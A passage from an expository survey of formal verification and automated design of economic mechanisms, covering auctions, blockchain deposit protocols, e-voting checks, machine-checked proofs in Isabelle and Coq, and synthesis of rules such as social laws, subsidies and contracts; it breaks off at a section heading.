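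If Ann dislikes playgrounds, she reports −1. Half the time the playground gets built anyway, which lowers her expected payoff by 1/2. She receives 3/2 and pays Ben 5/4 on average, so she expects to lose 1/4 overall. If she lied and reported +3, she would expect to lose 5/4. Honesty is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but once Ann knows she dislikes playgrounds, she would rather not take part. If she had to decide before knowing her type, she would expect to gain 5/4 and would join.

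Mittelmann and colleagues state as a general result that truthful reporting is an equilibrium under the dAGVA mechanism, but interim individual rationality fails. Whether it fails in a particular case depends on the options and the values. For example, if Ann and Ben use the mechanism to allocate a free painting that each values at 0 or 1, neither expects a loss.

They also model a type of auction that uses randomness. Each bidder can accept a fixed, fairly high price immediately or take a chance. If nobody accepts, the mechanism sells the item to one of the highest bidders at random. Bidders who value the item above some threshold accept the fixed price, and the rest take a chance.

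One of the examples contains an error that a checker would have found. According to the paper, the Dutch auction has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the bidder with the highest value wins and pays that value in full. In the auction with steps of one third, this means that bidders accept as soon as the price reaches their own value. If the painting is worth 1 to Ann, she gains nothing, whatever Ben's type. She would still win against two of Ben's three types if she waited for the price of 2/3, and her average gain would be 2/9 if the types are equally likely, so the strategies aren't an equilibrium.

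The paper reports no runs on a computer, perhaps because the check is so computationally demanding. Strategies in Probabilistic Strategy Logic may be random, so there are infinitely many of them even if they are memoryless, meaning they can't depend on the past, and a checker can't try them one by one. The known algorithm for memoryless strategies needs computer memory that grows triply exponentially with the length of the formula and exponentially with the size of the model. If strategies may depend on the past, the problem is undecidable. The result shows that an algorithm exists for memoryless strategies, but it doesn't yet provide a practical tool for real auctions.

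### Blockchain protocols with symbolic amounts

Incentives are especially important in blockchain protocols, where strangers exchange money through programs and often have no court to turn to. *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that checks such protocols automatically. The user describes the protocol as a game, and the tool checks two properties. One is incentive compatibility, which means that nobody profits from departing from the intended behaviour. The other is Byzantine fault tolerance, which protects honest participants even when others behave arbitrarily, including against their own interest. The tool either proves that both properties hold and provides defence strategies, or lists all possible attacks.

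A sale with a deposit shows why a protocol needs both properties. Ben pays Ann a price *p* in advance for goods that cost her *c* to deliver, and he gets her deposit *d* if she doesn't deliver. Not delivering saves her *c* and costs her *d*, so she has no reason to cheat if *d* is at least *c*. But Ben is safe from a loss only if *d* is at least *p*. With a price of 10, a delivery cost of 6 and a deposit of 7, a self-interested Ann delivers, but Ben loses 3 if her program crashes before she does.

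For protocols that fail, *CheckMate* can also calculate the weakest additional condition that would make them secure, if there is one. In the sale, *d* must be at least as large as both *c* and *p*. The tool can find such conditions because it translates the question into formulas about real numbers, in which amounts can stay symbols. One run then covers every possible price, whereas the auction models in earlier sections had to fix a list of prices and a step between them. The formulas have to be linear, which rules out payments such as an unknown price times an unknown quantity.

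*Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) evaluates the tool on 15 models of decentralised protocols, board games and textbook games. A deposit that is large enough in the model may be too small in practice if Ann can make money elsewhere when the sale collapses, for example by betting on the price of the goods.

### Larger models with hidden information

Voting protocols combine the two main difficulties, because voters and coercers see only part of the state and verification has to establish what they can bring about. *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties* (2023), a study of an existing e-voting protocol, notes that researchers have rarely tried to verify actual requirements on realistic systems of this kind. It describes any single technique as unlikely to be enough, and combines several.

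Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, develops approximation techniques for ATL with hidden information and strategies without memory. Dima explains in his review of the thesis that the approximation is meant to avoid the standard algorithm, which guesses a strategy and then verifies it. Kurpiewski replaces the original formula with two that are easier to check, a lower bound and an upper bound. If the lower bound is true, so is the original. If the upper bound is false, the original is false too. Otherwise, the method gives no answer.

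A simple upper bound comes from letting participants see the whole state, since anything they can achieve with less information they can also achieve with more. A lower bound comes from a cautious backward search that adds positions in groups. For a single participant, a group consists of positions that look the same to her, and the search adds it only if one action leads from all of them into the set. Three questions from earlier examples have different results:

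| Question | Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ann be sure of getting the painting in the Dutch auction? | true | true | yes |
| Can she be sure of getting it for 1/3? | false | false | no |
| Can the robber be sure of opening the safe without seeing the code? | false | true | none |

In the first case, bidding at the opening price works whatever Ben's type is. In the second, Ben can bid earlier, and Ann couldn't stop him even if she knew his type. In the third, a robber who saw the code could open the safe, but no single digit works for both codes. The correct answer is therefore no, but the two bounds can't establish it, so the checker has to run an exact search instead.

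For the exact search, Kurpiewski's tool builds strategies step by step and discards partial strategies that can't be better than others. If two partial strategies cover the same situations and the second can lead to every position the first can, the tool can drop the second. It also merges states, skips equivalent orders of events and builds local models, which describe the system from one participant's point of view and simplify everything else.

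Kurpiewski applied these methods to the endgame in bridge, teams of drones that measure air pollution, factories with transport robots and the e-voting protocol Selene. He reports that they were often several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools, and that they gave conclusive answers for models with millions of states that exact methods couldn't handle. The models TLC searched for PaxosLease were far larger, with billions of states, but that search didn't involve checking what anyone could bring about. How often the bounds agree depends on the model, so a designer can't know in advance whether the approximation will settle a question.

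Tools for participants who see everything have also advanced. The version of PRISM-games used for the microgrid didn't allow simultaneous choices, but PRISM's case studies now include concurrent games, as well as applications to autonomous driving and drone mission planning.

### Participants who don't play equilibria

All results about equilibria assume that participants find their best strategy and expect the others to do the same, but people often do neither. Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga (2025) point out in *NatSTV* that voters make mistakes, ignore instructions and skip steps that are too complicated or take too long, and that this can compromise the security of an election. Participating programs can have faults, or their owners may have given them goals that the designer didn't expect. A property that holds in every equilibrium may therefore fail soon after deployment.

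The objection is strongest for mechanisms with several equilibria. In the pump example with two required reports, a household that expects its neighbour to stay silent does best to stay silent too, so the pump can stay broken even though both households are perfectly rational. The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how they would come to expect the better outcome.

One reply is to design mechanisms with dominant strategies. In a second-price auction, Ann doesn't need to predict Ben, because bidding her true value is never worse than any other bid. But she still has to believe that honesty is best. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* notes that this is plausible for a simple second-price auction. When the proof is complicated, unconvinced bidders may strategise unpredictably, which limits designers to simple mechanisms. The paper proposes formal proofs that a computer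 can check on the bidders' behalf. Bidders would still have to trust the checking program, and those who distrust the auctioneer may distrust it too.

Designers can also drop the assumption of rationality and ask what a coalition can guarantee whatever the others do, as the check for Byzantine fault tolerance, ATL and rPATL do. Such guarantees are the safest, since they hold even against participants who are malicious, confused or broken, but they are hard to obtain. Simaitis calls such analysis pessimistic, because a player who faces enemies may need a very different strategy from one who faces people pursuing their own goals. For example, if two reports are required, Ann can't guarantee that the pump is repaired, even though Ben would also gain from the repair.

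A compromise is to consider only strategies that people could plausibly follow. In Natural ATL, an ability counts only if a short list of rules is enough to exercise it. For example, a voter's list might be to raise an alarm if the printed ballot shows the wrong name, and otherwise to put the ballot in the box. The designer sets a maximum length, and the checker looks for a list within it. A protocol that passes the ordinary ATL check may fail this one if voters need thirty rules to protect their votes.

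The limit on strategy length should apply only to the people the mechanism is supposed to serve. An attacker may be an expert with a computer and plenty of time, so a check that also limits attackers to short strategies would miss complicated attacks. People may also fail to follow even a short strategy. To cover voters who forget to look at the printed ballot, the designer has to include forgetting as an action in the model and check what happens to the election when some voters forget.

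## Proofs for any number of participants

Every check so far fixed the number of participants in advance, at two bidders, three acceptors or seven households, and a result for three bidders doesn't prove anything about thirty. Suppose the software for a second-price auction sets the price at the higher of the first two other bids on its list and ignores the rest. With three bidders there are only two other bids, so the price is correct and the software passes every check. With a fourth bidder it can fail. Suppose the painting is worth 1/3 to Ann, the first two rivals on the list bid 0 and the third bids 1. If Ann bids honestly, she loses. If she bids 1 and wins the tie, she pays 0 and gains 1/3, so the auction is no longer strategy-proof.

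A check with four bidders would catch this fault but miss one that appears only with five or more. To cover any number of participants, a designer can merge them into a small model and prove that the merging preserves the property, or write a general proof and have a machine check it.

### Merging the rivals

Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos (2008), in *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions*, first ran SPIN on the second-price auction without simplifying it. With whole-number bids from 0 to 1,000, the check of strategy-proofness took about 8 seconds for 600 bidders and ran out of memory at 700. The 600-bidder run can't have been exhaustive if each bidder could choose any bid, because the number of possible bid combinations has 1,801 digits. The researchers used a SPIN option that saves memory by keeping only a few bits per visited state. When two states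 have the same bits, the search skips the second.

They then shrank the model. Let v be what the painting is worth to Ann. The smaller model groups her rivals by whether they bid more than v, exactly v or less, and records only which groups have anyone in them. At least one group must, so seven combinations cover any number of rivals. Ann's own bid is also higher than v, equal to it or lower, which gives SPIN 3 × 7 = 21 cases. It checks that bidding v always earns Ann at least as much as any other bid.

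The model calculates with these groups instead of numbers. A bid above v minus a bid below v is always positive, but the result may be below, equal to or above v, so SPIN tries all three. Like the coarse model of the locks, the small model is meant to cover everything that can happen in the real auction. A failure in the small model may be a false alarm. But if honesty is best throughout the small model, it is also best in the real auction, for any number of bidders and bids of any size. Tadjouddine and colleagues also deleted the lines of the program that don't affect Ann's gain, such as the calculation of Ben's. The check then took a quarter of a second and 3 megabytes of memory.

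Two of the three researchers had earlier used Alloy, a tool that looks for counterexamples up to a size the user sets. They applied it to a second-price auction with two bidders and to a small auction of several identical items. The results covered only those sizes.

The weak point of the newer method is the part that people did by hand. For v minus a lower bid, the published subtraction table gives only "lower than v", but if the bid is 0, the result is v. The small model therefore lacks a case that occurs in the real auction.

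Comparing two gains is a bigger problem. Suppose all the rivals bid well below v. In a first-price auction, Ann gains 0 by bidding v and more than 0 by bidding slightly less, yet both gains belong to the group "lower than v". A checker that treats gains in the same group as equal wrongly passes the first-price auction, while one that doesn't raises a false alarm about the second-price auction. In a second-price auction, Ann's price depends only on the other bids, so any two winning bids earn her the same gain. The groups don't record this fact, so to avoid both errors, somebody has to add it to the model and prove it.

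### Small cases and induction

Sometimes a computer can settle the smallest case and a proof by induction can extend the result to all the others. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, describe how Tang and Lin did this in 2009 for Arrow's theorem. The theorem is about rules that combine the voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking. It states that no rule meets all of these conditions:

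- If every voter prefers a to b, the combined ranking puts a above b.
- The order of a and b in the combined ranking depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose ranking always prevails.

Tang and Lin proved by hand that if no rule works for two voters and three candidates, none works for any larger election. Two voters can submit 36 pairs of rankings, and a rule assigns one of six results to each pair, so there are 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) possible rules. A satisfiability solver ruled them all out in less than a second. Only 94 of the rules meet the second condition, and by reading through these, Tang and Lin found a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

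Geist and Endriss applied the method in 2011 to rules for ranking sets of objects. Their program searched about a million combinations of conditions and cases in about a day and found 84 impossibility theorems. One shows that no ranking can satisfy all four conditions from a published theorem when there are four or more objects.

The method depends on the induction step. The faulty auction at the start of this section passes with three bidders but fails with four, so no one could prove the step from three to four.

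### The second-price auction in general

A short argument covers every case of the second-price auction. Let v be what the painting is worth to Ann and p the highest of the other bids. If she wins, she pays p, whatever she bid.

- **Bidding v wins.** Then v is at least p, and she gains v − p, which is 0 or more. Any other winning bid earns her the same, and a losing bid earns her 0.
- **Bidding v loses.** Then v is at most p, and she gains 0. Any other losing bid also earns her 0, and a winning bid earns her v − p, which is 0 or less.

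No other bid is ever better than v. The argument does not depend on the number of bidders, a price step or a highest possible bid, so it replaces the 96 comparisons on the grid of four amounts and covers far more cases.

Kerber and colleagues worked out these four cases because the textbook proof they started from, by the economist Eric Maskin, was too sketchy for a computer to check. Maskin states that bidding too low changes Ann's outcome only if the highest other bid lies strictly between her bid and her value. This overlooks ties. Suppose the painting is worth 300 euros to Ann, she and Ben both bid 200, and the tie-break favours Ben. Ann loses a painting she could have won for 200 by bidding honestly, even though Ben's bid isn't strictly between 200 and 300. The theorem is still true, because the tie only makes the low bid worse, but a theorem prover would have rejected this step.

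The prover they used, Isabelle, also requires details that a reader would supply without thinking. There must be at least two bidders, since otherwise "the highest of the other bids" is the maximum of an empty list. The set of bidders must be finite, so that a highest bid exists. Every value must be a non-negative real number.

To deal with ties, the Isabelle version treats an auction as a relation between bids and outcomes. The theorem compares every outcome the rules allow after an honest bid with every outcome they allow after a different one. It therefore holds for any tie-break, including a coin toss. But the comparison would be trivially true for any bids that had no allowed outcome, so a separate proof has to show that there is always one.

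### Several items and generated code

*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) deals with this question for auctions of several items, where bidders can bid on any set of items. The seller chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids. Each bidder then pays the difference between the highest total the other bidders could have reached without her and their total in the chosen allocation. Economists call this the VCG mechanism, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

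Suppose Ann bids 2 for a lamp and a table together, and Ben and Carla each bid 2 for either one alone. Ben and Carla get one item each, for a total of 4. Without Ben, the best total would be 2, and Carla's bid contributes 2 to the chosen allocation, so Ben pays 0. Carla pays 0 by the same calculation.

The researchers set out to prove in Isabelle that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, that no item goes to two bidders, and that nobody's payment is negative. All three properties hold in the example, even though Ann offered 2 and the seller gets nothing.

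They wrote two definitions of the auction, a textbook-style description of which allocation should win and an algorithm that finds it. Isabelle can automatically translate the algorithm into a program, and a proof that the two definitions agree ensures that the program follows the textbook version. This proof was still in progress in 2013, but Kerber and colleagues report that the group had finished it by 2015.

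The generated program stores prices as exact fractions, but bidders type decimals into a web page. Somebody has to write the code that converts between the two, and nobody has verified that code, so a mistake in it could still give the painting to the wrong person.

### Incentives as a comparison of two runs

The combinatorial proofs don't cover incentives. In 2005, Pauly proposed a way to include them by extending a standard calculus for reasoning about programs. In that calculus, {P} π {Q} means that if program π starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, it ends in a state satisfying Q. Pauly reinterpreted the formula for mechanisms to mean that an equilibrium with result Q exists. He required the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, and he used the calculus to verify simple mechanisms such as the Dutch auction.

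*Computer-aided verification in mechanism design*, by Gilles Barthe and five colleagues, takes on a much harder case. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian had found a construction that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism in which honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It replaces each participant's report with a stand-in before the algorithm sees it. For Ann, it works as follows:

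1. The mechanism draws several types at random from the known distribution and puts Ann's report at a random place among them. These are the buyers.
2. It draws an equal number of further types, the stand-ins.
3. For every buyer and every stand-in, it calculates how much the buyer would value the outcome on average if the algorithm received that stand-in.
4. It runs a VCG auction in which each buyer gets one stand-in. The algorithm receives the stand-in that went to Ann's report, and Ann pays the price.

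Suppose the algorithm gives the painting to whoever reports the lowest value, so Ann would normally want to understate hers. In the construction, the auction assigns the lowest stand-ins to the buyers with the highest values, so she gets the advantage of a low report without having to lie.

The original proof relies on honesty being best for Ann in the VCG auction and on everyone's stand-ins having the same distribution as real types. The averages in step 3 are therefore correct even though the other participants also go through the procedure.

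To check this by machine, the researchers wrote a program that calculates Ann's expected payoff and treated honesty as a relation between two runs of it. They used a language called HOARe², in which annotations can mention the value of a variable in both runs. In essence, the annotations are:

type₁ = type₂, report₁ = type₁, payoff₁ ≥ payoff₂

Ann has the same true type in both runs. She reports it in the first run and may report anything in the second, and her payoff in the first must be at least as high as in the second. Another annotation states that if one quantity is at least as large as another for every random draw, its average is also at least as large, so it is enough to compare runs that use the same random draws.

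HOARe² turned the annotated program into a list of logical conditions that together imply honesty. Automatic solvers proved all but three. The researchers proved two of these, both minor, by hand in the theorem prover Coq. The third was the fact about the distribution of the stand-ins. They proved it with EasyCrypt, a tool for proving that two programs are equivalent, by rewriting the procedure in stages. Choosing Ann's place after the auction instead of before makes no difference, because all the buyers are independent draws from the same distribution. The auction only rearranges the stand-ins, so picking one of them at random is equivalent to a single fresh draw.

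The result holds for any number of participants, any set of types and any algorithm. It also includes a proof that honesty is best in the VCG mechanism, which HOARe² completed automatically once it had the annotations. However, the proof assumes that the program has the exact averages in step 3. A program that estimated them from samples would need a further proof.

### Checking a stock exchange

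*Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) applies machine-checked proof to real trading. Many stock exchanges open the day with a call auction, in which buyers and sellers submit orders for some time and the exchange then matches them at one price. Regulators require the matching to be fair, meaning that an order may trade only if every order with priority over it on the same side trades in full. Priority goes to the better price, then to the earlier order. The matching must also have the largest volume possible at a single price.

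The researchers wrote a matching algorithm and proved in Coq that it always meets these requirements. Prices are whole numbers of the smallest currency unit, which avoids rounding. The researchers then wanted to compare the algorithm's results with those of an exchange, but two correct matchings can differ. Suppose Ann wants one share and Ben two, while Carl offers one and Dora two, all at the same price. It is fair for Ann to buy from Carl and Ben from Dora, but it is also fair for Ann to buy from Dora and Ben to buy one share from each seller.

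In both, however, each person trades the same number of shares. Garg and colleagues proved that this is true of any two fair matchings with equal volume. Suppose Ann bought more in the first matching than in the second. Since the totals are equal, another buyer, say Ben, must have bought less in the first. If Ann has priority, the second matching is unfair, because Ben bought shares while her order was incomplete. If Ben has priority, the first is unfair for the same reason. A program can therefore detect violations by comparing the quantities for each order.

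The researchers ran the comparison on one day's data for the 100 largest stocks on an exchange they don't name, and it flagged three stocks. For each, the exchange had failed to match a sell order that had no minimum price. The raw data showed a change to each order whose price was exactly the final auction price and whose timestamp matched the auction to the microsecond. A trader could hardly have entered such a change, so the researchers suspect the exchange's own system made it. When they removed the three orders, the violations disappeared. The exchange may have been applying a rule that the researchers didn't know about, so the anomaly remains unexplained and doesn't prove that the algorithm was faulty.

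### What the proofs cost

The Isabelle files for the second-price auction total 404 lines, with 185 in the main file. A one-page proof of Arrow's theorem took 350 lines in Isabelle and 1,100 in another prover, Mizar. The double-auction project has about 9,000 lines with 450 lemmas and theorems, which is still small compared with the proof of an operating-system kernel.

Line counts exaggerate the difference from a paper proof, since formal proofs use many short lines. A fairer measure is the ratio of the two texts' sizes after compression, which is typically about four. Kerber and colleagues got a ratio of only 1.1 for the second-price auction because they had already written out the paper proof in unusual detail, and the ratio doesn't count that work.

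The choice of prover also matters. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013) compares four systems on the second-price theorem from an auction designer's point of view. Isabelle did well, but Caminati and colleagues still describe writing proofs in it as labour-intensive and requiring a deep understanding of the system. Its automatic tools work best on small steps and otherwise run out of time. Geist tried to automate a proof entirely by giving three automatic provers a theorem about ranking sets of objects, but none had found a proof after 120 hours of computing.

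#### Proofs written by AI

Language models offer another way to get the missing steps. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) combines them with an automatic search for invariants. Finding invariants is often the creative part of a proof about a protocol, and a solver can try to confirm an invariant once it has been proposed. All the auction proofs above date from 2024 or earlier and relied on human authors and conventional solvers, so they can't be used to estimate how much labour a language model would save.

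A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. If a language model proposes a false step, the prover rejects it, wasting only computing time. A reviewer can therefore skip the proof and read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and any axioms the prover accepted without proof.

Those parts need more care if a language model wrote them too. If it defines a second-price auction in a way that no auction can satisfy, the theorem "honesty is best in every second-price auction" is vacuously true. A false axiom can make false theorems provable. HOARe² accepts annotations about basic operations, such as averaging, as axioms, so people have to check them.

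### Choosing what to prove

Mistaken proofs don't seem to have done much damage in economics. Kerber and colleagues doubt there has been a single disastrous case, and think the field's bigger errors probably come from poor models and mistakes in data and code. If they are right, machine-checked proofs of known theorems remove a fairly small risk, and somebody still has to decide which theorem the mechanism needs.

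Caminati and colleagues are similarly modest about auctions, pointing out that the best-known failures often arise from how the auction interacts with the wider economy. In one of their examples, a government sells two licences one after the other and sets the minimum price of the second at the price paid for the first. A company can then bid so much for the first licence that only a monopolist could afford the second. No competitor buys it, and the company has the market to itself. A proof that each auction is strategy-proof on its own would still be valid, but the government needed a theorem covering both sales and the competition afterwards.

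One way to look for gaps in a specification is to ask how many outcomes it permits. The requirements for call auctions fix how much every order trades, and Garg and colleagues call them "an almost complete specification", but they don't fully determine the price. If the only buyer bids 10 for a share and Carl, the only seller, asks 4, every price from 4 to 10 satisfies the requirements. The verified algorithm uses the asking price of the last seller it matches, so Carl gets 4. If he expects a bid of 10, he can get more by asking 9. A designer who wants Carl to set his asking price at what the share is worth to him has to add that requirement and change the pricing rule.

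## Deriving the rules from the properties

In all the examples so far, a person wrote the rules and a program or a proof checked them. In synthesis, the designer supplies only the specification, and a program returns either a mechanism that satisfies it or a report that none exists.

### A bridge for two vans

Ann and Ben drive delivery vans towards each other on a road with a one-lane bridge. In each round, each driver chooses to go or wait. A van that goes while the other waits gets across, and if both go, they crash. To keep the model small, we assume that each van returns by another road and is ready to cross again in the next round.

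The obvious specification is the safety property

G ¬(go(Ann) ∧ go(Ben))

or "the two vans never go in the same round". The rule "nobody may go" satisfies it, and a synthesis program that returned this rule would be working correctly. To get a usable bridge, the designer has to add a liveness property for each van:

GF go(Ann) ∧ GF go(Ben)

This means that at every point, each van still has a crossing ahead of it.

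A small search shows how much adding the liveness properties narrows the choice of rules. There are 64 rules with two internal states and a fixed starting state, where each state determines who goes in that round and which state comes next. Of these, 42 never cause a crash, including several under which nobody ever moves. Only two of the 42 also satisfy the liveness properties. Both make the vans take turns, one starting with Ann and the other with Ben. A rule with a single state can't satisfy all the properties, because it repeats the same choice forever.

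If the designer also requires Ann to go in every round, no rule works, however many states it has, because Ben could only cross by crashing into her. The search through 64 rules would find nothing, but that alone would not rule out a rule with three states. To show that no mechanism exists, the designer needs an argument that covers rules with any number of states.

The 64 rules also dictate what both drivers do, whereas a real mechanism only permits them to cross. Suppose the turn passes to Ben only after Ann has crossed. If her van breaks down on her turn, Ben waits forever. If the turn instead passes after every round, he can cross whatever she does. To make a synthesis program choose the second version, the designer has to require that each driver be able to keep crossing whatever the other does, for example with the ATL\* formula ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩ GF go(Ben) and the same for Ann, and keep the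 formula that forbids crashes.

### Barriers, fines and driving rules

If the barriers at the two ends of the bridge are never open at the same time, a head-on crash is impossible. Safety then doesn't depend on what the drivers want or how well they drive. A program that blocks forbidden moves as they occur can protect software in the same way. But the designer has to control the bridge, and the model has to include the possibility that a barrier sticks.

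Where that kind of control is missing, a fine can make the crash unprofitable. If going out of turn saves Ben a round that is worth 1 to him, a fine of 2 deters him as long as he expects to pay it more than half the time. It doesn't deter a driver for whom the round is worth 5, or one whose brakes have failed. (The repair to the microgrid scheme, which let the manager cancel jobs, was of this type.)

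The designer can also give each driver a rule that makes the combination safe. For example, Ann goes only in odd-numbered rounds and Ben only in even-numbered ones. An engineer can then check each van's program without looking at the other, but the combination is safe only if the clocks agree. If Ben's clock is one round off, both vans go at once, even though each program follows its rule.

### Social laws and norms

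In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied restrictions of the last kind, which they called social laws. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. It is useful only if the participants can still reach their goals, so a social law that bars everyone from the bridge is not useful.

Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge later translated the problem into ATL. They test a proposed law by deleting the actions it forbids from the model and checking an ATL formula in what remains. This test is quick, but deciding whether any suitable law exists is NP-complete.

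A social law can only forbid moves. The bridge as described has a single state, in which both vans are waiting, so a law has to forbid Ann, Ben or both from going, and anyone it forbids never crosses. A useful law becomes possible once the designer adds a traffic light to the model, which creates two states. The law can then forbid Ann from going in one state and Ben from going in the other.

The test also assumes that everyone obeys the norms. Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani therefore studied enforcement, using concepts from mechanism design to analyse norms for participants whose preferences are expressed as LTL formulas. Whether such a participant complies with a norm depends on what she loses by breaking it.

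### Subsidies that steer the equilibria

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, keep the players' moves fixed and change the payoffs. Their framework allows subsidies but not taxes. A designer with a fixed budget adds rewards to states, separately for each participant, so that the Nash equilibria satisfy a temporal formula. The weak version of the problem requires at least one equilibrium to satisfy the formula, while the strong version requires that an equilibrium exist and that all equilibria satisfy it.

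The extended version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this with two delivery robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot shuttles between opposite corners, one robot on each diagonal. A move costs 1, and each arrival at the next corner earns 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either of the two middle squares, and earns a net 1, or 1/2 per move. Neither robot has a reason to prefer one middle square to the other, so in some equilibria they keep meeting in the same one.

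The remedy is to give the first robot an extra reward of 1 whenever it arrives through the lower middle square, in either direction, and to give the second robot the same reward for arriving through the upper one. A robot on its approved route now receives 1 per move, and any robot that keeps using the other route receives less. In every equilibrium, the robots eventually settle on separate routes.

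"Eventually" is a serious limitation here, because a robot's payoff is its long-run average, which no finite number of moves can change. A robot could take the wrong route and collide a thousand times first and still be in equilibrium. The subsidies therefore prevent endless collisions but don't guarantee the safety property "the robots never collide". Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards can't always secure safety properties, and suggest making rewards depend on what has happened so far.

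The budget also doesn't cap the total payout, because it counts each reward once even though the robots collect it on every trip. For example, four rewards of 1 use up a budget of 4, but the designer pays out an average of 1 per round for as long as the robots run.

#### Finding the subsidies

For the weak version, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess a way of distributing the budget.
2. For each participant, calculate the highest average payoff she can secure if all the others turn against her.
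3. Look for an execution that satisfies the formula, pays everyone enough, and never gives anyone a chance to do better by leaving it.

Such an execution is the result of an equilibrium, because the other participants can threaten to punish whoever departs from it. There may be many distributions to consider, such as 135,751 for two participants, 20 states and a budget of 4.

Both versions are PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas, which makes them much easier than checking equilibria when the participants themselves have LTL goals, a problem that takes doubly exponential time. GR(1) is a restricted class of formulas stating that if certain conditions keep recurring, certain others do too. The liveness requirement for the bridge fits this form. For GR(1) formulas, the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is one level harder. Adding a minimum for the participants' total payoff, or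 for the worst-off participant's payoff, doesn't change these complexity results.

Gutierrez and colleagues expect that efficient implementations are possible, but they give complexity results and no run times. They also assume that the designer knows every participant's payoffs in advance, which is reasonable for robots that the designer programmed but not for an auction, where the designer doesn't know the bidders' values.

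### One contract for each part

The odd-and-even rule for the bridge is a simple case of contract-based design. Each part of a system has a contract that states what that part assumes about the others and what it guarantees. The contract for Ann's van guarantees that it goes only in odd rounds and assumes that Ben's goes only in even ones. A checker then examines each van separately, replacing the other with its contract. For ten programs with 100 states each, this can replace a search through up to 10²⁰ combined states with ten much smaller searches.

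The reasoning looks circular, since Ann keeps her promise if Ben keeps his, and Ben keeps his if Ann keeps hers. It still works for safety properties, because if each van sticks to its rounds as long as the other has done so, neither can be the first to break the arrangement. It fails for liveness properties. If Ann promises to go eventually if Ben does, and Ben promises the same about Ann, both can wait forever without breaking a promise.

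In *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025), the assumptions, the guarantees and any requirements that the parts share must be safety properties. Liveness may appear only in the goals of individual parts. Each formula has a score between 0 and 1, and a system passes if it always achieves the best score that circumstances permit.

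In one example, two transport vehicles and a camera vehicle serve a building site. Each vehicle's own goals count for 1/6 of the score, and answering every call from the site counts for 1/2. The transport vehicles should avoid bad weather and regularly spend two steps in a row at their base. If calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible score is 5/6. The two transport vehicles can share the bad-weather trips and each score 1/2 on their own goals, or one can make all the trips, give up its time at the base and score 0 while the other scores 1. The contract specifies which of these divisions are acceptable and what each vehicle may rely on.

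Dewes and Dimitrova tested a prototype on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and stopped any run after 30 minutes:

| System | Parts | Contract check (s) | Recheck after changing one part (s) | Check of the whole system (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 | 24 | over 1,800 |
| Shared tasks | 4 | 50 | 4 | 34 |
| Shared tasks, larger | 6 | 156 | 13 | 289 |
| Helping robots | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
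| Helping robots | 5 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 | 10 | over 1,800 |

Checking the whole system directly was faster in three of the six cases, so contracts save time mainly for complicated specifications. Rechecking after a change was fastest in every case, which is probably the more useful result for a mechanism whose participants update their software at different times.

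Somebody still has to write the contract, and a failed check may mean only that the contract was too weak. Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a suitable contract exists for every system that meets its specification. But the contract in their proof contains each part's full program, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a contract short enough to be useful. The framework also assumes that the parts cooperate, so it doesn't address whether Ann would rather break her contract.

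### Whole mechanisms from Strategy Logic

Laws, subsidies and contracts all start from an existing model. Automated mechanism design, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in the early 2000s, creates the rules. Researchers have mostly treated it as an optimisation problem, using linear programming, evolutionary search or neural networks to find, for example, the auction with the highest revenue in a given setting.

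Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, start from formulas in quantitative Strategy Logic, which is SLK[F] without the knowledge operator and hidden information. The program receives only a formula, rather than a model to check, and has to determine whether any model satisfies it, a problem called satisfiability. If the program produces such a model, that model is the new mechanism.

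Because formulas have values between −1 and 1, the program can also look for the best mechanism when a perfect one doesn't exist. If all facts take their values from a finite list, a formula has finitely many possible values. The algorithm tries them from highest to lowest and stops at the first one that some mechanism achieves. This is useful when reasonable requirements conflict. For instance, a designer who insists on budget balance can ask for the highest total value compatible with it.

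#### Why two cases are solvable

No algorithm can solve the problem for every specification. A program could try larger and larger mechanisms until it found a suitable one, but it would search forever if none existed.

Mittelmann and colleagues show that the problem is solvable if the designer fixes the set of actions in advance or if the participants take turns. They again assume a finite list of values. They unfold the unknown mechanism into a tree whose branches are its executions, and represent a strategy as marks on the tree that show what the participant does at each point. If the set of actions is fixed, a fixed number of yes-or-no marks per point is enough. If participants take turns, the marks only have to show which position the mover chooses next.

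The phrase "there is a strategy" now means "there is a way to mark the tree". A tree automaton can check such statements. It reads a tree from the root down, the way a Büchi automaton reads an execution. If it accepts any tree, it accepts one with only finitely many different subtrees, and that tree can be turned into a finite mechanism.

In this construction, strategies may depend on the whole past. Restricting them to strategies without memory makes synthesis undecidable, even when the set of actions is fixed or the agents take turns, although the same restriction made it easier to check a given auction.

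#### Two auctions

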